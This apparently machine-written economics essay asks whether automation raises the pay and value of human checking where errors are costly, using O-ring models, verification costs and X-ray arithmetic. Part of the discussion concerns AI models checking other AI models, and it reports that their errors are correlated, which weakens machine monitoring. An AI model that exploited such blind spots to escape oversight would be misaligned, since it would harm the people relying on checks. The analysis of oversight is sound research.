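# Will automating routine work raise the value of human oversight where failure is costly?

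## What it would mean for human oversight to gain value

Human oversight means approving, monitoring, correcting, taking over or signing for a machine's work. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does a good deal of the writing, reading and calculating that firms and hospitals used to pay people to do, and oversight is a growing part of the work those people have left. Economists disagree about whether this makes the remaining work more or less valuable.

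The value of human oversight may depend largely on how much harm a mistake does. If a language model gets a kettle's capacity wrong in an online shop's product description, a customer might return the kettle and the shop would lose perhaps $50. Far more harm can follow when software reads a chest X-ray as normal and the patient has a tumour. *Average malpractice payouts for diagnostic errors in physician office settings*, from the trade publication Becker's, put the average payment for a missed lung cancer at $555,000, and the money is the smaller part of the harm.

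Clinics pay people to check X-rays, but hardly any shop would pay someone to check a kettle. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* describes a Singapore clinic where AI has sorted chest X-rays since January 2025, and every image still goes to a radiologist, including those the software marks as normal. ChestLink, a product already on sale that appears in Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, instead signs off the X-rays it finds normal without a radiologist and sends the rest to a person. The question is whether human checks will become worth more as machines take over routine work, and whether the people who do them will be better off.

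### Tasks and routine work

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks, because machines seldom take over a whole job. A radiologist reads images, but also talks to surgeons, decides whether a patient needs another scan and trains junior doctors. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. They classed driving through city traffic and deciphering the handwriting on a personal cheque as not routine, because nobody could write down the rules for doing them.

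Machines can now learn a task's rules from examples, so the review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds the old line between routine and nonroutine work too blunt for current AI. A wider definition would count a task as routine if its steps are regular enough for someone to write down or for a model to learn from examples, whatever the task's prestige. Reading a normal chest X-ray may well be routine in this sense, even though the person reading it trained for a decade.

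Oversight can be routine too. Autor and his co-authors listed monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line as a routine task. So supervising a process is not necessarily hard to automate.

The work left to people after automation often differs from the original job. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) presents a theoretical model of jobs as sequences of steps, in which a worker who hands a run of steps to AI needs only the skill to verify the end result. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) add a second condition for the firm. The machine must produce something cheaply, and a person must also be able to verify it at a cost the firm can bear.

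### What overseers do

A person can oversee automated work by approving each step, as when a coding agent asks before it runs a command. They can monitor the process and take over when something goes wrong, as pilots do with an autopilot. They can check whether the finished work is correct, which is called verification. Or they can sign for the result and be responsible if it turns out to be wrong.

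These forms come apart in practice. In a study that Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) reports, radiologists read scans with the help of draft reports from First Read, an investigational AI system made by the company Aidoc. Other radiologists then graded the reports without knowing which ones had involved AI. The graders verified the work and answered for none of it. (They found discrepancies in 3.3% of the chest X-ray reports that radiologists wrote with the software and in 4.8% of those written without it, so the unaided human is no perfect benchmark either.)

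Signing without checking is the more worrying combination. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who each receive the same AI draft of a financial brief that would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One compares the draft with the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. Both briefs carry a human name, and the buyer may not learn for months which one was checked. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, use a formal model to show why a sensible worker might skip the check. The worker bears the effort of checking, while much of the loss from an error can fall on the institution.

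How much checking a piece of work needs depends on the machine's reliability, meaning how consistently it does the work correctly, including in rare and difficult cases. A machine can get a task right once without being reliable. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested 72 combinations of model, task and tool design, covering six document tasks from financial services, and ran each combination three times. In 57 of the 72, the tool got everything right in a single run on a single case. Only 32 met a standard suited to real use: 99% accuracy across every run, the same answer to the same input, citations that occur in the source, and confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones. Four of the six tasks used synthetic documents, which are cleaner than real ones, so the gap is probably wider in practice.

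Failure cost is the loss that follows if a piece of work is wrong and nobody catches it in time. The loss can grow the later the error is found. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, points out that a faulty car part disrupts the line if workers find it at assembly, sends whole units to repair if they find it at the final test, and may injure someone if it reaches the market. Failure cost also has little to do with difficulty. In Ahuja's tests, almost no error was acceptable when extracting fixed fields from fund documents, yet every model got every field right. One task can also have two failure costs. When a fund screens its investors against a list of names, a missed match is a regulatory incident, whereas a false match takes a little staff time.

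### Three meanings of value

Saying that oversight "gains value" could mean that the most a buyer would pay for one check rises, that checkers earn more per hour, or that buyers pay for more hours of checking in total. Writers on the subject easily switch between these meanings, even though one of these quantities can rise while another falls.

Chest X-rays show the gap between what a check is worth and what it earns. The *2026 Final Medicare National Fee Schedule* lists the American public insurer's fee for a physician's reading of a one-view chest X-ray as $8.47, while the reading guards against losses in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. A price reflects what the next supplier would charge, which is why water is cheap although nobody can live without it. The X-ray fee also reflects what a government programme decides to pay.

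Hourly pay also depends on speed. Before expenses, that fee brings in about $170 an hour at twenty readings an hour and about $340 at forty. Software that halved the reading time could therefore double a radiologist's hourly income. If Medicare then halved the fee and the number of X-rays stayed the same, hourly income would return to its original level, but there would be half as many paid hours.

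Pay and employment can also move in opposite directions when a machine takes over only some of a job's tasks. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), a study of employers' plans for AI, summarises a result by the economists Autor and Thompson about expertise, the ability that takes training to acquire and that keeps untrained workers out of a job. When automation removes the inexpert tasks from an occupation, the remaining work demands more expertise, so wages rise and employment falls. Removing the expert tasks has the opposite effect. Overseers in the same occupation may therefore become both better paid and fewer.

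### The value of one check

What a buyer would pay for a single check is the easiest of these to pin down. Let *p* be the chance that the machine's output is wrong, *L* the failure cost, *q* the chance that the checker catches an error that is there, and *c* the cost of checking. Without a check, the buyer expects to lose p × L on each item. With a check, only the errors that slip past the checker do damage, so the expected loss shrinks to p × (1 − q) × L, and the buyer pays *c* on top. The difference between the two is the value of the check:

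V = p × q × L − c

Suppose the error rate is 2% and a checker catches half of the errors. (Half is only a round number, and how often people catch a machine's mistakes is disputed.) For the kettle, with L at $50, the check is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $50, or $0.50, before its cost. A minute and a half of work at $20 an hour uses that up. For the X-ray, with L at $500,000, the same check is worth $5,000, which is ten thousand times as much because L is ten thousand times as large.

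If the machine improves until it errs in 0.02% of cases, the value of checking the X-ray falls from $5,000 to $50, a 99% drop, even though the disease and the checker haven't changed. A buyer would still pay $8.47 for that check, so people will keep doing it, but the kettle check is now worth half a cent and nobody will do it.

Setting V to zero gives the error rate below which checking is no longer worth its cost, c ÷ (q × L). Baudin recounts that the quality-control pioneer W. Edwards Deming proposed a version of this rule in 1986. Deming said a factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a bad one, and otherwise inspect none. He assumed that inspectors catch every defect. At $8.47, the X-ray check is worthwhile until the machine's error rate drops below roughly one in 30,000.

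Real systems are some way from that. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a commercial AI model silently alongside normal care at five British hospital sites for a year. The model called 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays normal, and 31 of those were clinically significant misses. That is 0.05% of all the X-rays, but 0.25% of the ones called normal, which are the ones a hospital would consider leaving unread. At the 0.25% rate, with the other numbers unchanged, a human check on a "normal" X-ray is worth about $620.

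The check may be worth much less, depending on whose loss counts. Many misses never lead to a claim, and *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Siegal, Small and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 53% of the office-based diagnostic claims that the malpractice insurer Coverys closed between 2020 and 2024 ended in a payment. If one miss in a hundred cost the hospital $500,000 and the others cost it nothing, the check would be worth $6.20 to a hospital that counted only its own legal bills. That is less than the fee, though the patient's stake would be unchanged. A good part of the argument over oversight is about which loss, L, the person paying for the check has to face.

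### What the formula leaves out

The formula's most obvious omission is false alarms. It counts the bad work a checker stops but not the harm done by stopping good work. In the study *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared 25,104 X-rays with their written reports and flagged 5,289 apparent discrepancies, of which 47 were clinically relevant misses. The false alarms did little harm there because a radiologist could dismiss most of them at a glance and got through the whole set in under five hours. Where each alarm sends a patient for another scan or freezes a payment, the harm could outweigh the value of the check.

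The formula also gives the value of one check, but not how many checks there will be or how long each will take. Lijo's model treats checking as a search in which longer looking finds more errors, with diminishing returns. In his worked case, an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to unwind if it escapes. A worker who weighs these costs correctly should check for about twelve minutes when 10% of drafts are wrong, for less than one minute when 1% are wrong, and not at all below 0.85%. Until the machine's error rate falls to that threshold, improving the machine saves time but leaves the share of drafts that go out with an error at 0.85%. By this arithmetic, a firm whose error rate fell from 10% to 1% would need about fifteen times as many drafts to keep the same checkers busy. The number of paid hours depends on whether output grows that fast,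 which is a separate question.

Pay for checking also depends on how many people can do it. V is the maximum price of a check, and the supply of checkers affects how close pay comes to that maximum. According to *AI and jobs*, tools that lower the expertise a job requires enlarge the pool of applicants and reduce the wage premium, the extra pay that one group receives over otherwise similar workers. Licensing rules can keep the pool small regardless of the technology.

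A buyer also has to know *p*, and mostly learns it by checking. To show with 95% confidence that a machine errs less often than Lijo's 0.85%, someone must check 352 drafts and find no errors. By the same reasoning, showing that a machine's error rate is below the X-ray threshold of one in 30,000 takes nearly 90,000 scans without an error. Guessing *p* instead is risky. In an experiment with an AI reviewer, Lijo told it that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they did, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

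Some people expect machines to produce so much, and so few people to be able to judge it, that human checking will become scarce and be paid accordingly, especially where L is large. Catalini, Hui and Wu hold a version of this view. Others expect oversight to lose value along with the work it oversees, because error rates will fall until checks are worth little, machines will do the checking too, people will sign without looking, or displaced workers will crowd into the job until it pays badly.

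## The case that oversight becomes scarce and well paid

The argument for well-paid overseers starts from products that one bad step can ruin. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart because a seal called an O-ring failed, and the quality of the other parts made no difference. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production on this idea. In the model, making a product takes several tasks, and a worker can make a mistake in any of them. Each task's quality is scored from 0 for useless to 1 for perfect, and the product's quality is all of these scores multiplied together.

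When the quality levels of tasks are multiplied together, small differences in quality have large effects. Ten tasks done at 0.99 give a product worth 90% as much as a perfect one, while ten done at 0.95 give one worth only 60% as much. A careful worker also adds more value alongside other careful workers. Raising one task from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 2.5% of a perfect product's value if the other nine tasks are at 0.95, and 3.7% if they are at 0.99. Kremer concluded that people who make few mistakes will end up working together, and that wages will rise steeply with skill.

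The same arithmetic applies when the careful colleagues are machines. If reliable machines do nine of the ten tasks, the person who does the tenth should be worth more than before. The economist David Autor reached this conclusion in 2015, writing that making some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster increases "the value of the remaining human links in the production chain" (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work*, 2022).

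Suppose the last step people still do is a check. Its value, p × q × L − c, depends on the failure cost L, which may grow as the rest of the product improves. A wrong dose, for example, matters much more in a treatment that would otherwise have worked than in one that would have failed anyway. Machines may also produce far more work that needs checking, while the number of people with the experience to check it barely changes. Together, these changes would raise checkers' pay, and the effect should be strongest where L is already large.

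### What workers do with the time they save

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds AI and the worker's time to Kremer's model. As Imas describes the setup in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs*, a worker divides a fixed number of hours among the tasks of a job, and the quality of each task rises in proportion to the hours spent on it. The firm can rent a machine to do any task at a fixed quality, θ, for a fixed price. Once a machine does a task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better.

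Suppose a worker has one unit of time to divide among three tasks. The quality of each task equals the time she spends on it, and output is the product of the three qualities. Working alone, she spends a third of her time on each task, and output is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 0.037. If a machine does one task at a quality of 0.4, she can spend half her time on each of the others, and output is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.10. If the machine does two tasks, she spends all her time on the third, and output rises to 0.4 × 0.4 × 1, or 0.16. If the machine does all three, output falls to 0.064.

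Output more than quadruples between the first case and the third, even though the machine is barely better than the worker was when she had to rush. Automating a single task raises output as long as the machine's quality is above 0.15, even though she managed 0.33 on that task herself, because the time she gets back adds more to output than the lower quality takes away.

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, labour income can rise when firms automate part of a job, because automation raises the value of the remaining bottleneck tasks, which limit the value of the whole product. They conclude that popular indices of "exposure" to AI, which add up the tasks in a job that AI could do, overstate how many workers will lose out when the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others.

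They also find that firms may automate in jumps even if machines improve smoothly. Suppose the machine's quality is 0.5 and renting it costs the equivalent of 0.10 in output per task. Automating one task raises output by 0.088, which is less than the rent, but automating two raises it by 0.213, which is more than the 0.20 rent for both. An office might therefore ignore a technology for years and then reorganise around it all at once.

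Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), a blog post that reproduces the paper's abstract, adds the comment that labour's share of income is unlikely to collapse. But the three-task example supports that only up to a point. When machines do the other two tasks at quality θ, the worker's presence on the last task raises output from θ³ to θ². She therefore adds

θ²(1 − θ)

The value of θ²(1 − θ) is 0.096 at θ = 0.4. It peaks at 0.148 when θ = 2/3, then falls to 0.081 at 0.9 and about 0.01 at 0.99. The θ² factor is the O-ring effect, in which better work around her makes her task worth more. The 1 − θ factor is how much better she does the task than the machine would, and it shrinks to zero as the machine approaches her quality.

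Economy-wide models can produce the same rise and fall. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), automation at first benefits workers almost exclusively, but total wages then reach a ceiling and decline while output keeps growing. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) covers the last stretch before full automation, when labour income is proportional to the share of tasks that still need people multiplied by a term for the productivity of the rest of the economy. If that share halves, the productivity term has to double to keep labour income the same.

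The case for well-paid oversight depends on machines being much better at some tasks than at others. If the machine stays at 0.4 on the last task while it reaches 0.9 on the other two, the worker adds 0.9 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.4), or 0.486. That is six times what she adds when the machine reaches 0.9 on all three tasks. Anyone who expects oversight to become valuable has to explain why machines would lag at oversight in particular.

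### Why checking might be the task where machines get stuck

The bottleneck may be judgement, the ability to see what is worth doing and what a good result looks like. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) treats AI as a tool that people with judgement operate. According to the summary in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, it concludes that better tools make flexible human judgement more valuable and full automation less likely. Catalini, Hui and Wu, who wrote that summary, disagree. They expect machines to acquire judgement too, and think the lasting limit is how much machine work people have time to verify. Someone who can easily judge the work of one AI agent can't judge the work of a hundred running at once.

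They compare two costs for every task. The cost to automate is the task's complexity divided by computing power times the stock of available knowledge, so it falls as either one grows. The cost to verify is

w(S) × t / S

where S is the checker's experience, w(S) is the pay that such experience commands, and t is the feedback delay, meaning the time it takes for the truth about a result to come out. A compiler reveals a programming error in milliseconds, whereas a venture capital investment may take years to prove good or bad. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee how something will turn out without waiting. Computing power can grow without any obvious limit, but experience builds up slowly in people who have a fixed number of hours.

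The formula multiplies pay by the delay because the checker is answerable for the result until the outcome is known, and she (or her employer) wants to be paid for that risk, even though she doesn't spend those years checking. This fits an investment manager better than a radiologist. A missed tumour can take a year or more to become apparent, yet Medicare pays $8.47 for the reading. For short checks with slow consequences, the formula probably overstates what buyers pay now, although it may be a fair guide to what they would pay if checkers bore the whole loss.

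Since a firm needs both costs to be low enough, the possible combinations give four zones of work.

| | The buyer can afford a check | A check costs more than the buyer will spend |
|---|---|---|
| **A machine is cheaper than a person** | Safe Industrial Zone: predicting the shape of a protein | Runaway Risk Zone: long-term corporate strategy |
| **A person is cheaper than a machine** | Human Artisan Zone: repairing a boiler | Pure Tacit Zone: settling a feud between two departments |

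(Catalini, Hui and Wu use protein folding as an example of easy verification and corporate strategy as an example of the opposite. The two examples in the bottom row are only illustrations.)

Progress in AI lets machines do more tasks cheaply, but it does little to make those tasks affordable for people to check. More and more of the work that machines could do cheaply therefore lands in the Runaway Risk Zone, where people can't afford to check it. The paper's model counts machine work as productive only in the Safe Industrial Zone, where tasks are both cheap to automate and affordable to check, so verification limits output. If machines could do 80% of all tasks cheaply but people could afford to check only 30%, at most 30% would count, and extending the machines to 100% of tasks wouldn't raise that limit.

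The scarce human input then becomes more valuable. Catalini, Hui and Wu combine verified machine work with human steering and checking in a formula where each depends on the other. If both have equal weight, quadrupling verified machine work doubles what an extra hour of oversight adds to total labour input. An experienced person's hour adds more than a beginner's, and firms can't make up for missing experience by adding beginners' hours.

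The model reaches its conclusion too easily because it assumes that unchecked machine work adds nothing to output, and does harm where the machine's aims have drifted from what people wanted. But the online shop in the kettle example gets plenty of value from product descriptions that nobody reads before they go live, because 98% of them are right. Where failure does little harm, the limit on output is much less strict than the model suggests. The limit is more believable for medical diagnosis and structural engineering, the paper's examples of work where someone must take responsibility for the outcome.

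The other feature is how Catalini, Hui and Wu define oversight. Once a check can be reduced to a measurement, such as a test that a program either passes or fails, they count it as ordinary execution. Oversight in their sense therefore can't be automated, because any check that firms automate stops counting as oversight. This is a reasonable way to set up a model, but a person whose job is checking can still lose that work to automation. Catalini, Hui and Wu acknowledge the risk to pay, calling the scarcity premium "precarious" because a breakthrough in measurement could pull the wage for a task down towards the cost of computing. They also think that experts help to bring this about, since their corrections become training data.

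### When checkers become too expensive

Catalini, Hui and Wu also warn that overseers could become too expensive to hire. Suppose a checker with four times the experience works four times as fast but commands eight times the pay. Each check then costs twice as much, although it takes a quarter of the time. They call this "verification cost disease", after the older idea that services such as live music get more expensive because wages rise everywhere while a quartet takes as long to play as ever. Once a check costs more than the buyer will spend, the buyer uses the machine without it.

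The most a buyer would pay for oversight depends on whose losses it counts. At twenty X-rays an hour, a hospital that values each reading at $50 could pay a radiologist up to $1,000 an hour. A hospital that counts only its own legal bills, and so values a reading at $6.20, would pay at most $124 an hour, less than Medicare's fees already bring in for that work. Scarcity could therefore raise pay at the first hospital, but the second would stop buying checks before scarcity affected pay.

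Catalini, Hui and Wu expect firms to hire experts in health care, finance and defence, where regulators or courts make failure expensive, and to do without them where harm is spread thinly and nobody has to pay for it. Firms that hire experts would still check only a sample of the machines' work, because the number of checks can't grow as fast as the number of agents. The best-paid experts would probably work at a few large companies that can afford to insure the results. Oversight could therefore become very valuable and still employ few people, who might not work where mistakes harm the public most.

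Podcast notes on Kremer's model and AI, published by the economics newsletter Empiricrafting, suggest that AI may raise the returns to highly capable people by removing the weak links around them, even as it automates more ordinary tasks. But the notes also conclude that substitution and reorganisation matter much more for the economy as a whole.

### The remainder effect

Theory can show that pay for the remaining work might rise, but evidence is needed to tell whether it does. *The Remainder Effect* (Bessen, Denk and Meng, 2022) offers some of both. Its title refers to the way automating some tasks raises the return to skill and effort on the rest.

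Their historical example resembles oversight. In the nineteenth century, American women made coarse cotton cloth on machines that did most of the weaving. The women replaced bobbins, straightened edges, watched for broken threads and stopped the loom to mend them, and the faster they noticed a fault, the more cloth they produced. A new weaver's hourly output quadrupled in about her first year. As inventors automated more of these tasks, each weaver tended more looms, so her skill at the remaining tasks affected more cloth. Weavers' output began to rise more steeply with experience, and their real pay rose substantially.

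A more recent study by Bessen and colleagues used online job advertisements in the United States from January 2014 to June 2019. They identified quarters when software developers suddenly made up a larger share of a firm's hiring, which they took as a sign that the firm was building its own systems. They compared these firms with others that would do the same later. After the increase, the firms offered 9.1% more for jobs made up of non-routine mental work, adjusting for occupation, experience and education. Pay offers for routine mental and manual jobs also rose, though by less, but the firms advertised fewer routine manual jobs and fewer jobs that don't need a degree.

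This is decent evidence that automation and higher pay can go together inside a firm while some groups get fewer openings. It is weaker evidence about oversight, because the figures measure advertised pay for people who kept all sorts of tasks, and checking the software may have been a small part of their work. Most of the jumps in hiring involved automation software, but only 31% involved AI skills, and the period ended before language models were widely used. Only about 1% of firms had such a jump, though they accounted for 77% of software developer hiring.

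The equation behind the remainder effect is also less favourable to the last overseer than the name suggests. When machines take over one more task, the wage falls by roughly one divided by the number of tasks people still do, which is about 10% with ten tasks left and about 50% with two. Greater efficiency, the better quality of the newly automated task, and the remainder effect itself all push the wage back up. But the remainder effect is multiplied by the number of tasks people still do, so, other things equal, it is weakest when only one or two are left. Bessen and colleagues also assume that machines do their tasks perfectly, which leaves nothing for an overseer to catch. Their model supports the idea that people who keep a good range of skilled tasks will earn more, but gives much less support to the idea that people who only check will.

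### Is a check a true complement?

Two things are complements if having more of one makes an extra unit of the other more valuable. People often argue that machines complement workers because workers with machines produce more per hour. Equitable Growth's *Has David Autor Gotten Himself Hopelessly Confused* objects that output per hour is an average, while complementarity depends on what an additional worker adds. In the three-task job with two tasks automated, output per worker rises from 0.16 to 0.81 as machine quality on every task improves from 0.4 to 0.9, but what the worker adds by doing the last task herself, rather than leaving it to a machine, falls from 0.096 to 0.081.

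More machine output means more items to check, so oversight complements the quantity of machine work. But it substitutes for the machine's reliability, because each check is worth less when the machine makes fewer errors, as in the X-ray arithmetic. For a check to hold its value as the machine improves, the cost of a failure has to rise about as fast as the error rate falls.

The last human task is also an attractive one to automate. Imas points out that if a job has twenty tasks and a firm automates one, it still has to employ someone for the other nineteen. If only one task is left, automating it saves the whole salary, so a firm would spend far more to do it. A reader commenting under Imas's article warns office workers that they will be "more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not".

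The same thing happens in the three-task example. Suppose keeping the worker costs 0.10 more than renting a third machine. When machine quality is 2/3, she adds 0.148, so the firm keeps her. When it is 0.9, she adds only 0.081, so the firm rents the third machine instead, though her pay might well have been rising until then.

The focus effect depends on workers putting the time they save into careful checking, and a worker whose drafting is now automated could instead spend it on something she likes better. Gans (2026), in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, models workers who enjoy some of their tasks. Under hourly pay, an employer can't get those workers to spend less time on the pleasant tasks than they would willingly spend, which gives it a further reason to automate those tasks. If checking is duller than the work it replaced, as many people would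 say it is, the saved time could raise the quality of checking by less than the O-ring arithmetic implies.

### Growth in demand

Even if each hour of oversight becomes more productive, the number of paid hours can fall. Imas gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each worker can now make ten, and customers still want only ten a day, the firm needs one worker. If customers buy far more calculators once they are cheaper, the firm may hire more workers.

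Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in sales for each 1% fall in price. Suppose software doubles the number of items a person can produce and check in an hour, and the price halves as a result. If the elasticity is 0.5, sales rise by 41% and hours of work fall by 29%. If it is 1.5, sales nearly triple and hours rise by 41%. Hours stay the same if it is 1. The weavers were a severe case, because the labour needed for a yard of cloth fell by 98% over the century, and mills would have had to sell fifty times as much cloth to keep weavers' total hours the same.

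Where mistakes are expensive, how much demand grows as prices fall probably varies a lot. Cheaper legal work might bring in many people who now go without a lawyer. Cheaper bridge inspections would hardly lead anyone to build more bridges, though they might lead a government to inspect existing ones every year instead of every second year. Sales also have to grow among customers who pay for a human check. If cheap AI brings in millions of new customers for tax advice but they all choose the version that no accountant has seen, demand for accountants won't rise.

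### How quickly new overseers can arrive

Scarcity also requires that other people can't easily take up the work. *GATE* (2025), which models how AI automation affects economic growth, links this to how fast workers move between tasks. Where tasks are complements, those that machines can't do hold back the whole economy, which tends to make them valuable. This bottleneck eases if displaced workers move into those tasks quickly and tightens if they move slowly. The model itself lets workers move freely among the remaining tasks, which is the less favourable assumption for a scarcity premium.

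The main reason to expect people to move into oversight slowly is that the work requires experience. If firms also stop hiring the juniors who would have become experts, as Catalini, Hui and Wu fear, supply will grow even more slowly, and those who already have the experience will gain for a time. But better tools would add to the supply of oversight, just as more experts would. Catalini, Hui and Wu want firms to invest in software that records what an agent did and shows failures sooner, which would let each expert check more and would also be good for safety.

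Whether oversight becomes scarce and well paid therefore depends a good deal on how much expertise the remaining check requires. Comparing the figures in a financial brief with the companies' filings, as the careful analyst in Lijo's example did, takes patience and probably a few weeks of training. If that is all that is left of the analyst's job, laid-off analysts and many other people could do it, and its pay would settle near what they earn elsewhere. Spotting an early tumour that the software has marked as normal still takes years of experience reading scans, so the number of people who can do it cannot grow quickly.

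## The case that oversight is automated or poorly paid

A shortage of people who can spot early tumours raises their pay only while hospitals need a person to do the work and that person can collect what it is worth. Economists have four independent reasons to doubt that both conditions will last. Machines may learn to do the checking. The price of computing may cap a checker's pay. High pay may attract automation and displaced workers. And the money may go to whoever employs, insures or licenses the checker.

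### Machines can learn to check from the people who check

When a radiologist corrects a machine-drafted report, she leaves a record of its errors that a developer can use to train the next model. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu call this the "codifier's curse". The argument assumes that ordinary checking leaves usable records, that models can learn expert judgement from them, and that experts will keep supplying them.

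In the paper's model, machine knowledge grows through research and by β × T, where T is the time experts spend on oversight and β is the rate at which digital systems capture their judgement. This second source of growth needs no separate funding because it is a by-product of paid checking. Records of unusual cases are the most useful. A radiologist earns her premium on the scans that the software handles badly, and each one she settles makes similar scans easier for the software to read.

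Experts could refuse to supply the records, but they would have to do so together. Suppose that 1,000 specialists can each earn $20,000 by labelling scans, and that a model trained on all the labels will reduce each specialist's later pay by $100,000. One specialist's labels are a thousandth of the set, so supplying them costs her only about $100 in later pay. She accepts, the others reason the same way, and each ends up $80,000 worse off.

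Corrections can only teach a model what the experts noticed, however. If the radiologist and the model both miss a tumour, the scan is recorded as normal. A machine checker may therefore miss the same errors as the machine it checks, which is the main reply to the argument. Catalini, Hui and Wu make this point themselves. They expect firms to use AI to check AI because it is cheap, and to become falsely confident as a result. Their model assumes that the two machines' errors overlap, but several groups have now measured the overlap.

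The chance that two checkers are both wrong depends on how often each is wrong, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation between their errors, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and higher if they tend to fall on the same items. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write it as

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked leading models from three companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With that correlation and an error rate of 8%, two such models would both be wrong 4.8% of the time, compared with 0.64% if their errors were unrelated. The second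 model would therefore catch about 40% of the first one's errors, while an independent checker of the same accuracy would catch 92%.

Buying the checker from a different company doesn't help much. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between models from the same provider. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 among 15 models that anyone can download. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the models' internal states it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The problem may also grow as models improve, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar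 mistakes.

People seem to make different mistakes from models. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested whether people and models can detect synthetic legal evidence. Four models tended to be right and wrong on the same images, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84, while the correlation between people and any one model was 0.26 to 0.34. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found a smaller gap, with a correlation of 0.41 between people's errors and a model's, and 0.60 between two models' errors. The people were about as accurate as the model (62.5% against 65.3%), so their different mistakes were an advantage.

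Still, a person has to be accurate as well as make different errors from the first model. Suppose her errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the model's. If she errs 8% of the time, she catches 64% of its errors, compared with 40% for the second model. If she errs 20% of the time, she catches 39%, which is no better than the second model, and she costs far more. Some cases are also hard for both people and AI, such as the mammogram lesions that radiologists struggle with (*Complementary Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

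Machine checkers can also improve without becoming more independent. If two models' error rates fell from 8% to 2% while the correlation of their errors rose from 0.56 to 0.7, the chance that both were wrong would still fall from 4.8% to 1.4%. Gorbett and colleagues likewise concluded that a checker's accuracy matters more than its model family. Combining different models also helps. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), several models together caught 83.3% of the errors that researchers had planted in papers, while the best single model caught 71.6%. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), however, even the combined reviews matched only 56.7% of the planted errors.

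Correlated errors therefore keep some human checks worth buying, but not all. The human check on a "normal" X-ray was worth about $620. If a second model first caught 40% of the misses, and the radiologist still caught half of the rest, her check would be worth about $370, and any hospital that counted the patient's whole loss would still buy it. But a check that costs $8 and prevents $10 of losses would then prevent only $6, and the buyer would drop it. Where failure is cheap or moderately costly, a mediocre machine checker is probably enough to end human checking.

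### The price of computing as a ceiling on pay

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that machines will soon be good at checking work. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he examines long-run wages if computers can eventually do all valuable work, each kind with a finite amount of computing, and if the supply of computing keeps growing without limit. He calls work a bottleneck, such as producing energy, if the economy can't keep growing unless that work expands or becomes ever more valuable. He calls the rest supplementary, such as hospitality, literature and judicial work.

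Suppose safety inspection is a bottleneck and only people do it. As computing grows, the economy makes more of everything else, while the amount of inspection stays the same. The price of inspection rises, as in the O-ring argument, until it exceeds the cost of having computers inspect. Firms then move some computing to inspection. The scarcity that made inspectors valuable therefore also gives firms a reason to replace them, and Restrepo concludes that every bottleneck is eventually automated.

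People can still do the work after that, but an hour of it is worth only the computing it saves. In Restrepo's notation the wage is

A × α

where α is the computing needed to do an hour of the person's work and A is what a unit of computing adds to output. If computers could do an hour of a radiologist's X-ray readings for $30, she could charge no more than that, well below the $170 or so that Medicare's fees now bring in, even though a missed tumour would be as harmful as before.

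People may always do supplementary work, but Restrepo expects its pay to be even lower relative to the cost of replacing them. Firms leave it to people only because so many are available that automating it isn't worth the computing power. Human oversight could survive in the same way, as work that pays too little to be worth automating.

Restrepo doesn't think this makes workers poorer as a group. Any group of workers could in principle set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so total wages can't end up below their pre-AI level. He adds that this argument weakens if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for land or energy. Even if total wages don't fall, labour's share of income goes to zero because wages stop growing with output.

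Restrepo also describes two ways of getting there. If computing is scarce, firms automate gradually and wages move smoothly. If firms lack the know-how to automate a task, they automate it as soon as someone works out how, and a worker whose last task is automated loses her whole scarcity premium at once. She could be paid extremely well until the day before, so high pay for overseers now wouldn't refute his argument.

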